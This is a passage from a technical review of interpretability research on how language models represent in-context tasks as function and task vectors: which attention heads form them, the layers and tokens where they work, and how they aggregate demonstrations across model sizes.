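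Recognition heads were largely the same across datasets, whereas learning heads varied widely. In three Llama models, disabling the recognition heads found on one set of film reviews drove accuracy close to zero on three other datasets, two of which test whether one sentence follows from another. The effect was smaller on two more datasets and generally weaker in Qwen models. These models may therefore use largely the same heads across datasets to identify the kind of answer, but different heads to choose the answer.

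Whether recognition heads or learning heads make the more useful vector depends on the task. On classification, vectors from recognition heads restored accuracy in most models to about the level reached with demonstrations, while vectors from learning heads restored less. When the task was to write a review with a given sentiment, which has no short list of possible answers, vectors from learning heads usually worked better. A test based only on classification could therefore mislead about which heads matter for other tasks.

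These roles don't transfer directly to FV heads. Both scores measure a head's direct effect on the label words, whereas a function vector works largely through later layers. Todd and colleagues mostly failed to rebuild function vectors from the vectors' most probable words, which suggests that a head could matter to a function vector and still have low scores. Many recognition heads also behave as induction heads, which are mostly distinct from FV heads.

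### Choosing heads without patching

The mean-field method of Adler and colleagues replaces patching with a comparison between a head's actual and predicted output. For prompts that end in a colon, they compute

$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{p}\, a(p) - \hat{a}$$

where $a(p)$ is the head's output on prompt $p$ and $\hat{a}$ is the prediction for a colon in ordinary text. They rank heads by the length of $r$, then add up $r$ for the chosen heads to make the vector.

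The method and the usual one had comparable accuracy on six tasks in GPT-J and Gemma 2 2B. For each task, vectors were extracted from 20 word pairs and tested on 40 others, and this was repeated with three different splits of the pairs. Seven to ten of the ten chosen heads stayed the same when the pairs used for extraction changed.

The two methods may choose different heads even though their accuracy is comparable. The length of $r$ measures how unusual a head's output is, whether or not that output helps the model find the answer. When Adler and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2, a small, older model, by a related measure on ordinary text, five of the top seven mainly carried information about token positions. So a head could rank high on task prompts because it responds to the layout of the list, and a head with a small but effective output could rank low.

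If two mostly different sets of heads produce equally good vectors, the model carries the task information redundantly, and no single set is solely responsible for it. Ranking the heads differently can also select heads with a different role. For example, the heads behind the concept vectors of Opiełka and colleagues hardly overlap with the FV heads and can't replace them in zero-shot prompts.

### How to measure the minimum

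To find out whether the necessary number grows with size, a researcher could repeat GPT-J's sweep across a family of models trained on the same data:

1. Choose tasks that even the smallest model can perform with demonstrations. Rank the heads by average indirect effect over all tasks, then separately for each task.
2. Build vectors from 1, 2, 4, 8 and more heads, up to the model's total. For each number, choose the layer and strength on development queries, so that a small set doesn't fail merely because its vector is too weak.
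3. Measure accuracy on separate test queries, and find $k^{*}$.
4. Remove heads from the successful set one at a time and retest. Two heads with nearly identical outputs can both rank high even though one of them, at double strength, would be enough. The ranking alone therefore gives only an upper limit on the minimum.
5. Repeat the sweep with randomly chosen heads and with another selection method, to see whether the result depends on the ranking.

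Two comparisons within the Pythia family could help show how the number of heads a task needs changes with model size. Pythia 410M has 384 heads and Pythia 1B has only 128, so if a task needs a fixed 2% of heads, it should need about eight in the smaller model and three in the larger one. If it needs a fixed number, the two models should not differ, and if the minimum rises with the number of parameters, the 1B model should need more. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B both have 1,024 heads, so the total number of heads could not explain any difference between them. The researcher should also report the combined width of the chosen heads, since each head in Pythia 1B is four times as wide as one in Pythia 410M.

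The three Llama 2 models would extend the test to 70 billion parameters, though the largest uses a different type of attention. At each size, the difference between the minimum number of heads in a shared set and in task-specific sets would measure how many extra heads the assumption of a fixed set adds. If this difference grew with model size, larger models would appear to need more heads under the usual method even if each task still used only a few.

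## Where in the network the vector is written and takes effect

The layers that contain the FV heads can be quite different from the layers where a transplanted vector works. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built the function vector partly from heads in layers 12 and 24 but inserted it at layer 9, before either of those heads would have run. The position in the prompt also matters, because a vector that works at the last token may do nothing one token earlier. When a paper places the task "in the middle layers", it may mean the layers of the heads that write the vector or the layers where a transplant works. These two sets of layers do not necessarily shift together as models grow.

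### Inserting a function vector at different depths

For most of their tests, Todd and colleagues inserted the function vector about a third of the way up the model:

| Model | Insertion layer | Layers in total | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 9 | 28 | 32% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 15 | 44 | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | 11 | 32 | 34% |
| Llama 2 13B | 14 | 40 | 35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 | 80 | 33% |

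The relative depth is nearly constant because the researchers set it at about a third, which they found "works well in practice". Better evidence comes from their layer sweeps, in which they added the vector at one layer at a time and measured zero-shot accuracy. Accuracy was generally high when they added the vector at early and middle layers, then fell steeply at later ones. The drop came at around layers 20 to 25 in Llama 2 13B (50–63% of the way up), after layer 48 in Llama 2 70B (60%), and about two-thirds of the way up in GPT-J.

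Results from the two Llama 2 models show that this limit depends more on relative depth than on the layer number. Todd and colleagues reached 84% accuracy by inserting function vectors at layer 26 of the 70B model, so the vectors do not always stop working by about layer 25. The fall was sharpest in the largest models.

By contrast, accuracy in GPT-J changed little from layer to layer on tasks whose answer is already in the prompt, such as picking the last item of a list, although many of these tasks still peaked in the middle layers. One third of the network's depth is therefore a reasonable default within a wide working range, not a measured optimum for every task.

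### Why a late transplant fails

After a function vector is transplanted, the model's later layers still have to combine it with the query and produce the answer. Transplanting the vector at layer 26 of Llama 2 70B leaves 54 layers to do this. Transplanting it at layer 60 leaves 20, and the layers that would normally use the vector have already run without it. The residual stream still carries the vector to the end of the network, but the remaining layers can't turn it into an answer.

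Todd and colleagues treat the drop in the vector's effect at late layers as evidence that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers. They contrast this pattern with that of the simple word-vector offsets studied earlier by Merullo and colleagues, which work best in late layers and have little or no effect in early ones. The layer sweeps alone don't identify the components that carry out the task. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* gives more direct support, since disabling selected later attention heads removed much of a trained vector's effect.

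Task vectors have an additional problem in late layers, where the copied state increasingly contains the answer to the dummy query. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports that late layers still contain information about the task, but no longer as a separate direction that a linear projection can recover. A failed transplant at a late layer therefore doesn't show that the task information is gone.

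A task vector also fails at layers too early for the state to contain the task. A function vector avoids this limit because the researcher builds it in advance and includes the outputs of later heads. The best layer for a task vector should therefore be later, on average, than the earliest layers at which a function vector works.

### The layers of the heads

In the Llama 2 models, the heads with the largest indirect effects cluster in the middle layers. GPT-NeoX is an exception, with its strongest heads mostly in layers 10 to 20 of 44, or 23–45% of the way up. Its function vectors still raised zero-shot accuracy to almost the same level as GPT-J's did, so there is no sign that the earlier heads weakened the vectors. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads lie slightly earlier than FV heads on average.

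A few FV heads are in very late layers. The one in layer 24 of GPT-J has only three or four layers above it, so there is little room for the processing that a function vector normally needs. This head may raise the right answer's probability more directly, for instance by promoting words of the right kind. If so, adding its output at layer 9 uses that output differently from how the model does.

### The same layer or the same relative depth

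Hendel and colleagues found that task vectors in LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B worked best at a "similar intermediate layer", even though the models have different numbers of layers. This wording suggests a similar layer number, because a fixed relative depth would mean a higher layer number in a deeper model. But they give no layer numbers for the peaks in the text, so they could have meant a similar relative depth. The table shows how much the two readings differ, using layer 14 and a relative depth of 35% as examples.

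| Reading | LLaMA 7B (32 layers) | LLaMA 13B (40 layers) | LLaMA 30B (60 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer number | Layer 14 (44%) | Layer 14 (35%) | Layer 14 (23%) |
| Same relative depth | Layer 11 (35%) | Layer 14 (35%) | Layer 21 (35%) |

Only the 30B model separates them clearly, because Hendel and colleagues' other four models have similar depths, between 28 and 36 layers.

The difference affects where the best layer should be in larger models. If the layer number stays the same, working out the task takes a fixed number of layers, and a deeper model uses its extra layers to apply it. In an 80-layer model, the best layer would then be around the 14th, less than a fifth of the way up. If the relative depth stays the same, both stages take more layers in a deeper model, and the best layer would be around the 28th.

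Later work favours relative depth. *One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov and Oseledets, 2026) found that task vectors in Llama 3 8B worked best at an intermediate layer, around the 15th. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) measured how easily the task could be decoded from the states of Llama 3.1 8B. Decoding peaked at layer 15 for labelling parts of speech and at layer 13 for bitwise arithmetic, and intervening at those layers changed the model's performance. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) averaged states over many prompts in Gemma 1 2B and chose layer 12 as the most effective.

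The evidence for the largest model comes from *Look Before You Leap* (2023), in which Variengien and Winsor moved residual-stream states between prompts for factual recall, translation and a simple induction task. The table's figure for Gemma 3 27B is the layer at which Li and colleagues most often got the best results with task vectors.

| Model | Layers in total | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
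| Gemma 1 2B | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 or 15 | 41% or 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 29 | 47% |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 40–43 | 50–54% |

The best layer rises from about 15 in the 32-layer models to about 40 in the 80-layer one, so its relative depth stays near one half. This comparison is rough because the model families, tasks and measurements all differ. Li and colleagues also tested only every sixth layer of Gemma 3 27B, so the true peak could be a few layers from the best one they found.

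Relative depth also varies. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* selected layers 41–71% of the way up pretrained models, based on how well a linear projection recovered the task. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* reports that interventions worked at about 30% depth in four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The best layers varied widely across the 36 models in Da Silva and colleagues' survey.

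Very small models may not fit the pattern. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) studied small transformers trained from scratch. The task vector appeared in the second-to-last layer of three-layer models, but in models with four or more layers, the task information was often spread over several layers, with no single layer standing out.

Llama 2 70B is also unusual in that all three tasks peaked in the same narrow band of layers, even induction, which the other models handled earlier than the other tasks. Falcon 40B, a model of broadly similar size, did not show this pattern. Variengien and Winsor suggest that the 70B model's scale or architecture could be responsible. In Llama 2 70B, function vectors work over a much wider range of layers, from well before layer 40 to about layer 48. The difference may be partly because a copied state must already be complete at the layer where it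 is inserted. A state copied at layer 26 may not yet contain the task, while a ready-made function vector already works there.

### Which token holds the vector

The most detailed evidence on token position comes from Li and colleagues' tests of Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Each demonstration had the form "Q: true", followed by a line break and "A: false". Five formatting tokens were therefore the same for every task: "Q", its colon, the line break, "A", and the colon just before the answer.

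The researchers copied the state at each of these tokens from a prompt with demonstrations and inserted it at the same token in a zero-shot prompt. They searched for the best layer separately for each token, so that using the second colon's layer wouldn't put the others at a disadvantage. Only the second colon reliably produced a working task vector. For the other tokens, accuracy was close to zero on most tasks in Gemma 3. The exceptions included matching products to companies and picking the first of five words. Li and colleagues think such partial successes probably reflect cases where the answer begins with the same token as the query.

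Information about the task was much more widespread. Li and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify, from the state at a single token, which of 14 tasks a prompt contained. After at least one complete demonstration, the classifiers were almost perfect at every formatting token. They remained accurate on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, so they weren't just recognising the words typical of each task. A classifier can therefore identify the task from a state that doesn't make the model perform it.

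The two kinds of information overlap only partly. In layer 29 of Gemma 3 27B, classifiers trained on the other four formatting tokens also identified tasks at the second colon. They were always right for tasks outside the list group and right 75% of the time for list operations, where guessing would give about 6%. But for the simpler tasks, only 40–60% of a classifier's direction lay within the 20 directions along which the working vectors varied most, compared with 10–25% for most list operations. The model seems to carry information that identifies the task through the prompt and add more at the second colon.

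Li and colleagues copied a state from the first colon, which comes before the query, and inserted it at the second colon, where it partly restored performance on some tasks. In Qwen3, a vector from the second colon also had some effect at other formatting tokens. The model can evidently make some use of a working vector at these positions, even though it doesn't usually form one there.

The vector appeared at the second colon in both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, and more demonstrations made it more effective for most tasks. As demonstrations were added, the vectors for a given task in Gemma 3 also generally became more alike and smaller in magnitude. In some Qwen3 models, they instead became more varied and larger in magnitude.

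### When a prompt contains several tasks

If the vector appears only just before an answer, a prompt that needs several unrelated answers should need several vectors. Li and colleagues tested this with queries such as "upper, Greece, artists", for which the model had to give an antonym, a capital and a French translation ("lower, Athens, artistes"). A task vector from the second colon usually supported only the first answer, so they also inserted vectors at the commas between answers. They took these vectors either from the colon or from the matching comma in a prompt with eight demonstrations. The table gives accuracy on the answer immediately after the comma.

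| Model | Vector from the colon | Vector from the matching comma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4% | 45.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4% | 29.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.3% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.3% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.1% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.4% | 24.8% |

The models evidently form much of the representation of each later task at the comma before its answer. The comma vectors had almost no effect on answers beyond the next one, with accuracy of at most 1.6%. Accuracy with the comma vectors was lower than for single tasks, and Li and colleagues suggest that the full representation is split between the colon and the comma. Neither model family improved steadily with size, so larger models in this range don't appear to combine all the tasks in one vector at the start. Tikhonov and Oseledets likewise found that complex tasks in Llama 3 8B relied on several vectors for different subtasks.

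*Single-Position Intervention Fails* concludes that the demonstrations' tokens jointly encode the task as a template for the output. Interfering with the query's position caused 53–100% disruption. Interfering with any one demonstration caused none, which fits a distributed template but also fits redundancy, since the remaining demonstrations still show the task. Single-token transplants do work for most of Li and colleagues' simple tasks, so the task could be represented across the prompt and still have a usable summary at the last token.

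### The failure of function vectors in Gemma 3

Function vectors worked in Qwen3 but failed in Gemma 3 at all three sizes. Li and colleagues ranked the attention heads separately for each task, used the top 16 in the 4B model, 48 in the 12B model and 80 in the 27B model, and searched for the best insertion layer. The failure therefore can't be due to using the same heads for every task or inserting the vector at a preset depth of one third of the way through the network.

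Li and colleagues suspect that the function vectors are too small relative to Gemma 3's residual stream. Each layer rescales its input before using it, so if the residual stream vector has a length of 1,000 and the function vector a length of 10, adding the function vector changes the layer's input by about 1% at most. They haven't tested this explanation by scaling up the function vectors. Scaling alone may not be enough, since function vectors still performed especially poorly in Gemma 2 27B when Da Silva and colleagues searched over different strengths.

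## How the vector is built from the examples in the prompt

A usable vector normally forms only at the token just before the answer, so attention heads at that token have to assemble it from the demonstrations. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) found that on some tasks, Gemma 2 2B adds information from earlier demonstrations to its representations of later ones before combining them, rather than processing each demonstration separately.

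### Linking the demonstrations, then gathering them

Their prompts had a tab between each input and its answer, and a line break between demonstrations. To block the flow of information from "Paris" to the final tab, for example, the researchers replaced the keys and values at "Paris" with those from a prompt of random words, but only when the final tab attended to "Paris". They did this in every head and layer at once, while all other tokens still used the original keys and values.

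They first kept only the routes needed to process each demonstration separately, which run from each input to its own answer, and from each answer and the query to the final tab. They then added links between demonstrations. For capitalisation, these links ran from each answer to all later answers. For the other tasks below, they ran from each input and answer to the next. The table gives accuracy with ten demonstrations. The unmodified models scored between 88% and 100%.

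| Task | 2B, separate | 2B, linked | 9B, separate | 9B, linked | 27B, separate | 27B, linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise | 55% | 97% | 16% | 97% | 34% | 90% |
| Country to capital | 41% | 80% | 78% | 89% | 80% | 89% |
| Present to past | 93% | 94% | 84% | 98% | 88% | 98% |
| Person to sport | 80% | 87% | 85% | 93% | 86% | 94% |

A fifth task, copying a word, needed no links at any model size. Bakalova and colleagues chose the links using the 2B model, and the same links recovered at least 90% of the larger models' accuracy. But the benefit of the links doesn't change consistently with model size. For capital cities it falls from 39 percentage points in the 2B model to 9 in the 27B model, while for past tenses it rises from 1 to 10. Each figure comes from 100 queries, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

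The researchers call the exchange of information between demonstrations contextualisation, and the gathering of information at the last token aggregation. In the 2B model, contextualisation happens in the lower half of the layers, and aggregation mostly in the middle and upper layers. The FV heads mainly perform aggregation. Most of the top ten heads for each task are in layers 12 to 17 of 26, and most copy information from the demonstrated answers to the final tab.

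The researchers altered this information in more specific ways to find out what it was. Accuracy didn't fall when the final tab read from other valid pairs for the same task, so the heads gather information about the task rather than the particular words. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, caused failure on four of the five tasks. The exception was naming an athlete's sport, where the model kept over 90% of its accuracy and apparently needed only examples that paired people with sports. The links between demonstrations mostly carry information about the kind of input or answer, such as "countries" or "capitalised words".

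Replacing the keys or queries used in aggregation with those from another valid prompt also made almost no difference. The heads evidently don't select the demonstration whose input most resembles the query, contrary to what some theories of in-context learning assume.

### Adding up one-example vectors

Wang and colleagues studied how the heads combine what they gather. They computed a function vector $v$ from a single prompt with $n$ demonstrations. They then masked attention so that the last token could read only demonstration $i$ and the query, and computed the vector again to get $v_i$. If the contributions simply add up, then

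$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

for some weights $w_i$. Fitting new weights to each prompt would make this easy to satisfy, so they used one set of weights for a whole batch of prompts. With $b$ numbering the prompts, they minimised

$$\sum_{b}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i^{(b)} - v^{(b)}\Big\|^2 + \lambda\|w\|^2$$

where the last term discourages large weights. For five-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B, the same five numbers have to reproduce a vector of 2,304 entries in every prompt.

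The rebuilt vectors were close to the real ones. The mean cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point in the same direction) was at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$ (the share of variation that the fit explains) was at least 0.875. A head adds up values, but that alone doesn't guarantee a close match. Its attention weights must sum to one, so hiding the other demonstrations changes the weight on the one that remains. Hiding them can also change the last token's query vector.

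The individual demonstrations account for only part of this fit, however, and much of it comes from what all vectors for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt each vector from the one-example vectors of a different prompt, the cosine was still often 0.80–0.85 and $R^2$ 0.70–0.80. Both measures fell to about zero when they scrambled the vectors' directions.

Rebuilt vectors also gave most of the original vectors' accuracy when inserted into zero-shot prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried 20 demonstrations on two tasks in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The fit was looser, with $R^2$ between 0.69 and 0.84 in the intact models, but the rebuilt vectors reached 82–112% of the originals' accuracy. Relative accuracy was highest where the fit was worst, for capital cities in the 9B model, so the part of the original vector that the sum missed there wasn't needed for the task.

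In the intact model, demonstration $i$ contains information from earlier ones, so $v_i$ isn't what the model would compute from that demonstration alone. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the fit with contextualisation blocked. The sum still worked well, but the weights changed.

### Prompts with ambiguous demonstrations

The exchange of information between demonstrations matters most when some of them fit more than one task. In a past-tense prompt, "make → made" is clear, but "let → let" could also be an example of copying. Bakalova and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on prompts in which seven of the ten verbs were ambiguous. The intact model scored 95%, but accuracy fell to 56% when the demonstrations were processed separately, and most of the errors were copies. Allowing links between neighbouring demonstrations raised accuracy to 68%, and a larger set of links that included the separators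 raised it to 90%.

The model might use the clear demonstrations to encode the ambiguous ones as examples of the past tense. Alternatively, it might encode in the clear ones that ambiguous ones surround them, which gives the clear ones more weight. To test this, the researchers replaced the information that the final tab receives from one group of demonstrations with information from a prompt that lacked the other group. Accuracy stayed at 90% when they did this for the ambiguous demonstrations, so any information those had taken from the clear ones was unnecessary. Accuracy fell to 46% when they did it for the clear demonstrations, which supports the second explanation.

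Wang and colleagues found a matching change in attention. In ten-shot past-tense prompts with three clear demonstrations, the FV heads gave the clear ones 32% of their attention to demonstrations when contextualisation was blocked. That is barely more than the 30% expected from their number. In the intact model, the share was 61%. The fitted weights for five-shot prompts in Gemma 2 2B show a similar shift:

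| Task | Contextualisation | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense, only 2nd and 4th clear | Blocked | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Past tense, only 2nd and 4th clear | Intact | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.50 | −0.01 |
| Country to capital | Blocked | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Country to capital | Intact | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

Later demonstrations generally have more weight when contextualisation is blocked. The two clear past-tense demonstrations have a combined weight of 0.52 with contextualisation blocked and 0.89 in the intact model. In the capitals prompts, where every demonstration is clear, contextualisation mainly removes the advantage of the latest ones.

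Even with contextualisation blocked, the heads attended more to the clear demonstrations in five-shot prompts. Giving all the demonstrations the same type of key removed this preference. Contextualisation strengthens the preference, but for most ambiguous tasks the last token's query vector must also contain information from the demonstrations. When Wang and colleagues computed that vector from a prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task, attention shifted towards the ambiguous demonstrations.

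### Where the heads look and what they copy

Contextualisation could improve a function vector by changing the queries and keys, which determine where the heads look, or the values, which determine what they copy. Wang and colleagues separated the two by taking queries and keys from one run and values from another. Let $F(a,b)$ be the zero-shot accuracy of the resulting function vector, where $a$ refers to the queries and keys and $b$ to the values. Each is 1 if it comes from the intact model and 0 if contextualisation was blocked. The contribution of where the heads look is

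$$\phi_{QK} = \tfrac12\big[F(1,0)-F(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[F(1,1)-F(0,1)\big]$$

and the contribution of what they copy, $\phi_V$, has the same form with the roles exchanged. Suppose accuracy is 40% with both blocked, 60% with only the queries and keys intact, 45% with only the values intact, and 70% with everything intact. Then $\phi_{QK}$ is the average of 20 and 25 points, or 22.5, and $\phi_V$ is the average of 5 and 10, or 7.5. Together they make up the whole gain of 30 points.

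The experiment covered six models, with five ordinary and five ambiguous tasks and prompts of 3, 5 and 10 demonstrations. The ambiguous tasks were also tested with two arrangements of the clear demonstrations, giving 30 settings per model for those tasks. The table counts the settings in which each contribution was at least 5 percentage points.

| Model | Ambiguous: where heads look | Ambiguous: what they copy | Ordinary: where heads look | Ordinary: what they copy |
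|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 4 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 19 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 7 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (tuned) | 24 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On ambiguous prompts, directing attention to the right demonstrations matters in all six models. Changes to what the heads copy matter much less in the largest model of each family. This could mean that larger models need less help from other demonstrations to represent each one, but the evidence for an effect of size is weak. The count in Gemma 2 rises before it falls, and the 8B Llama model is instruction-tuned while the smaller two are base models. Wang and colleagues also built the vectors from 20 heads in Gemma 2 2B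 and 9B but from 70 in the 27B model. The counts also leave out harmful effects, although changing the values sometimes made the vector worse.

All six models, which range from 1 to 27 billion parameters, can build the vector approximately as a weighted sum. Contextualisation usually improves the weights when demonstrations are ambiguous, but the models differ in how much it helps on a given task and in whether it also improves the content that the heads copy. Neither study tested a model of 70 billion parameters.

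### The theory of a single combined demonstration

Dong and colleagues also describe the task vector as a sum, but of a different kind. In their theory, a transplanted task vector imitates a single demonstration that blends all the real ones. They derive this from a simplified transformer that learns linear functions and uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that makes attention weights sum to one.

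In such a model, a single layer can predict the answer to a query $x$ from $n$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$ as

$$\hat y = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

Each demonstrated answer $y_i$ counts in proportion to the similarity between its input $x_i$ and the query $x$. Averaging the answers with these weights is the same as multiplying $x$ by the matrix $\frac1n\sum_i y_i x_i^{\top}$. Each demonstration can add a new direction to the possible answers, so enough demonstrations can specify a complicated mapping.

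A task vector replaces all the demonstrations with one weighted blend:

$$\bar x = \sum_i \beta_i x_i, \qquad \bar y = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$$

In a zero-shot prompt, this blend is the only demonstration available, so up to a constant the prediction is

$$\hat y = \bar y\,(\bar x\cdot x)$$

The term in brackets is a single number, so in this theory a task vector's predictions are all multiples of $\bar y$ and lie on a single line.

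Suppose a task swaps two words, represented by $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With both demonstrations in the prompt, the matrix swaps the words correctly, apart from a constant factor. If the model blends the demonstrations with equal weights of 1, then $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are both $(1,1)$. The prediction is then $(1,1)$ for either query, which is equally close to the right answer and the wrong one. This resembles Llama 7B's failure to switch the case of letters with a task vector.

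The evidence from other two-way tasks is less clear. With ten demonstrations, Llama 7B scored only 54% on translating between English and French and 52% on switching between present and past tense, so the task vectors' scores of 35% and 33% partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

Dong and colleagues reasoned that several task vectors should work better than one, and tested this in Llama 13B by replacing the state at every arrow in a prompt with a different task vector. With four demonstrations, accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% without a vector, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. The small gain is consistent with the theory but only weak evidence for it, because the demonstrations already supply more than one direction.

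The theory also doesn't easily explain why correct pairing matters. If all the weights $\beta_i$ are equal, shuffling the answers among the demonstrations changes neither $\bar x$ nor $\bar y$, so the blend contains no information about which answer belongs to which input. Unequal weights would preserve some of this information. But in Gemma 2 2B, mismatched pairs caused failure on four of five tasks, so its heads probably gather something closer to the relation between input and answer.

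The near-additive function vectors found by Wang and colleagues thus do not directly support this theory. Each vector in the sum can represent the task, and later nonlinear layers can use the total to produce answers in many directions. The predicted weights also match the evidence only partly. Dong and colleagues expect later demonstrations to count for more, and found this pattern when they altered demonstrations one at a time. In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern is clear when contextualisation is blocked but largely disappears in the intact model.

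### Small transformers trained from scratch

The training of pretrained models can't easily be varied, so *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* trained small transformers on artificial tasks to study which conditions make a task vector form. In one task, the model had to predict $y = w\cdot x$ from examples, where $w$ was a hidden list of six numbers that differed between prompts. Inserting a task vector into a prompt without demonstrations gave a three-layer model a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing, even though the model had not been trained with inserted vectors.

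The vector formed when each answer directly followed its input, but not when a separator stood between them. In language models, however, the vector is usually found at the separator. The researchers suggest that language models use the meaning of a separator such as an arrow as a cue to summarise the task. In the artificial prompts, inputs and answers always alternate, so a separator adds no information.

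Task vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and on problems with fewer hidden numbers. They were also clearest around the point where more demonstrations stopped improving the model's predictions, and often weakened after that. In eight-layer models, predictions made with transplanted vectors were little better than guessing, even though the models learned well from demonstrations. In-context learning therefore doesn't require a task vector at one token and layer.

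The researchers produced strong task vectors by adding a penalty to the training. At each step, they inserted the state from a chosen layer into a run without demonstrations and penalised the model for wrong predictions in that run. With this penalty, task vectors in eight-layer models worked nearly as well as demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was among the first. Accuracy with demonstrations stayed about the same on familiar tasks, and the models performed better when the task changed partway through a prompt.

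Bakalova and colleagues tested contextualisation on a similar regression problem by training models of 4 to 12 layers with some attention links removed. Shallow models did much worse when they had to process each demonstration separately, but regained their full performance with links among both inputs and answers. Extra layers can apparently make up for some of the missing links. This might help explain why links matter less for the capital-cities task in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, than in the 26-layer 2B model, but it doesn't explain the results for capitalisation.

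### Prompts that mix tasks

When half the demonstrations in a prompt show one task and half show another, no single task fits them all, whereas an ambiguous prompt still has one that does. If the vector is a weighted sum, a mixed prompt should produce a vector that falls between the vectors for the two tasks.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, first showed that models can perform several tasks at once when a prompt mixes examples of them. They gave 80 sums to Llama 3 70B, a quarter with answers in numerals and the rest with answers in English, French or Spanish words. For the query "91 + 83", the model gave one form of the correct answer a probability of 52% and the other three between 11% and 22% each. A model can do this without seeing mixed prompts in training. The researchers trained an 86-million-parameter model to retrieve the character at a particular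 position in a string, using the same position throughout each prompt. When they then gave it a prompt with equal numbers of examples for two positions, it gave each answer a probability of about 50%.

In Llama 3 8B, task vectors from mixed prompts did lie between those for the separate tasks, and their position followed the proportions of the demonstrations. Xiong and colleagues saw this in a two-dimensional projection chosen to separate the tasks, so the full vectors may differ in ways that the projection hides. They therefore also tested the idea by mixing two task vectors directly,

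$$v_\lambda = \lambda v_1 + (1-\lambda)v_2$$

and inserting the result into prompts without demonstrations. The model gave probability to both tasks' answers, but more of it went to irrelevant outputs than with real mixed prompts, especially for translation. The balance between the two answers also followed $\lambda$ less closely than it follows the proportions of real demonstrations. A mixture of task vectors therefore reproduces only part of the model's behaviour. Some of the difference may come from the ordinary weaknesses of task vectors, since even an unmixed one often does worse than demonstrations.

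Xiong and colleagues also compared Qwen 1.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on prompts that mixed six operations on a two-digit number. Larger models generally ranked more of the six correct answers among their six most likely outputs, and the probabilities they gave those answers matched the mix of demonstrations more closely. One of the operations was squaring the number, so part of the improvement may come from better arithmetic. The researchers didn't compare task vectors across these sizes, so their results don't show whether larger models also combine the vectors more accurately.

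## How strong the effect is at different sizes, and how far few-shot learning depends on it

Researchers can judge the strength of a function vector by the average indirect effect of single heads, the model's accuracy after a transplant, or the damage from ablation. The table compares three made-up models to show how these measures can give different results.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
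| How the task reaches the last token | One strong head | Ten weak heads | Ten weak heads, plus a separate route that is enough alone |
| Largest effect of one head | Large | Small | Small |
| Transplant of the heads' summed output | Works | Works | Works |
| Ablation of the same heads | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy collapses | Little loss |

Transplants alone would show no difference between these models. So even if function vectors work better in larger models, those models may not rely on them more. Weaker individual heads don't necessarily mean a weaker vector either.

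### The effect of a single head

The largest average indirect effect that Todd and colleagues measured falls from 0.053 in GPT-J to 0.047 in Llama 2 7B and 0.037 in Llama 2 70B. Size can't explain the first drop, because GPT-J and Llama 2 7B are almost equally large. They differ in training data and design, and GPT-J's attention heads are twice as wide. Only the second drop is between a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

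Transplants work in the 70B model, which fits the idea that larger models spread the task over more heads, but this is still an inference. A researcher could test it by replacing several heads' outputs at once on shuffled-label prompts and counting how many heads each model needs for the same gain.

The 70B model's effect could also be smaller because the model starts with higher accuracy on shuffled-label prompts. Dividing each model's largest effect by the share of these prompts it gets wrong gives 0.087 for GPT-J and 0.078 for Llama 2 70B, which narrows the gap between them from 30% to 11%. This explanation is an inference, and the correction is rough because it uses accuracy instead of probability and covers only six tasks.

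The choice of tasks may also matter. Todd and colleagues averaged each model's effects over the tasks it could do from demonstrations, so a more capable model's average may include harder tasks.

### Disabling FV heads and induction heads in 12 models

Yin and Steinhardt disabled FV heads to find out how much models depend on them, and compared the damage with that from disabling induction heads. They used seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models from 117 million to 1.6 billion, and Llama 2 7B.

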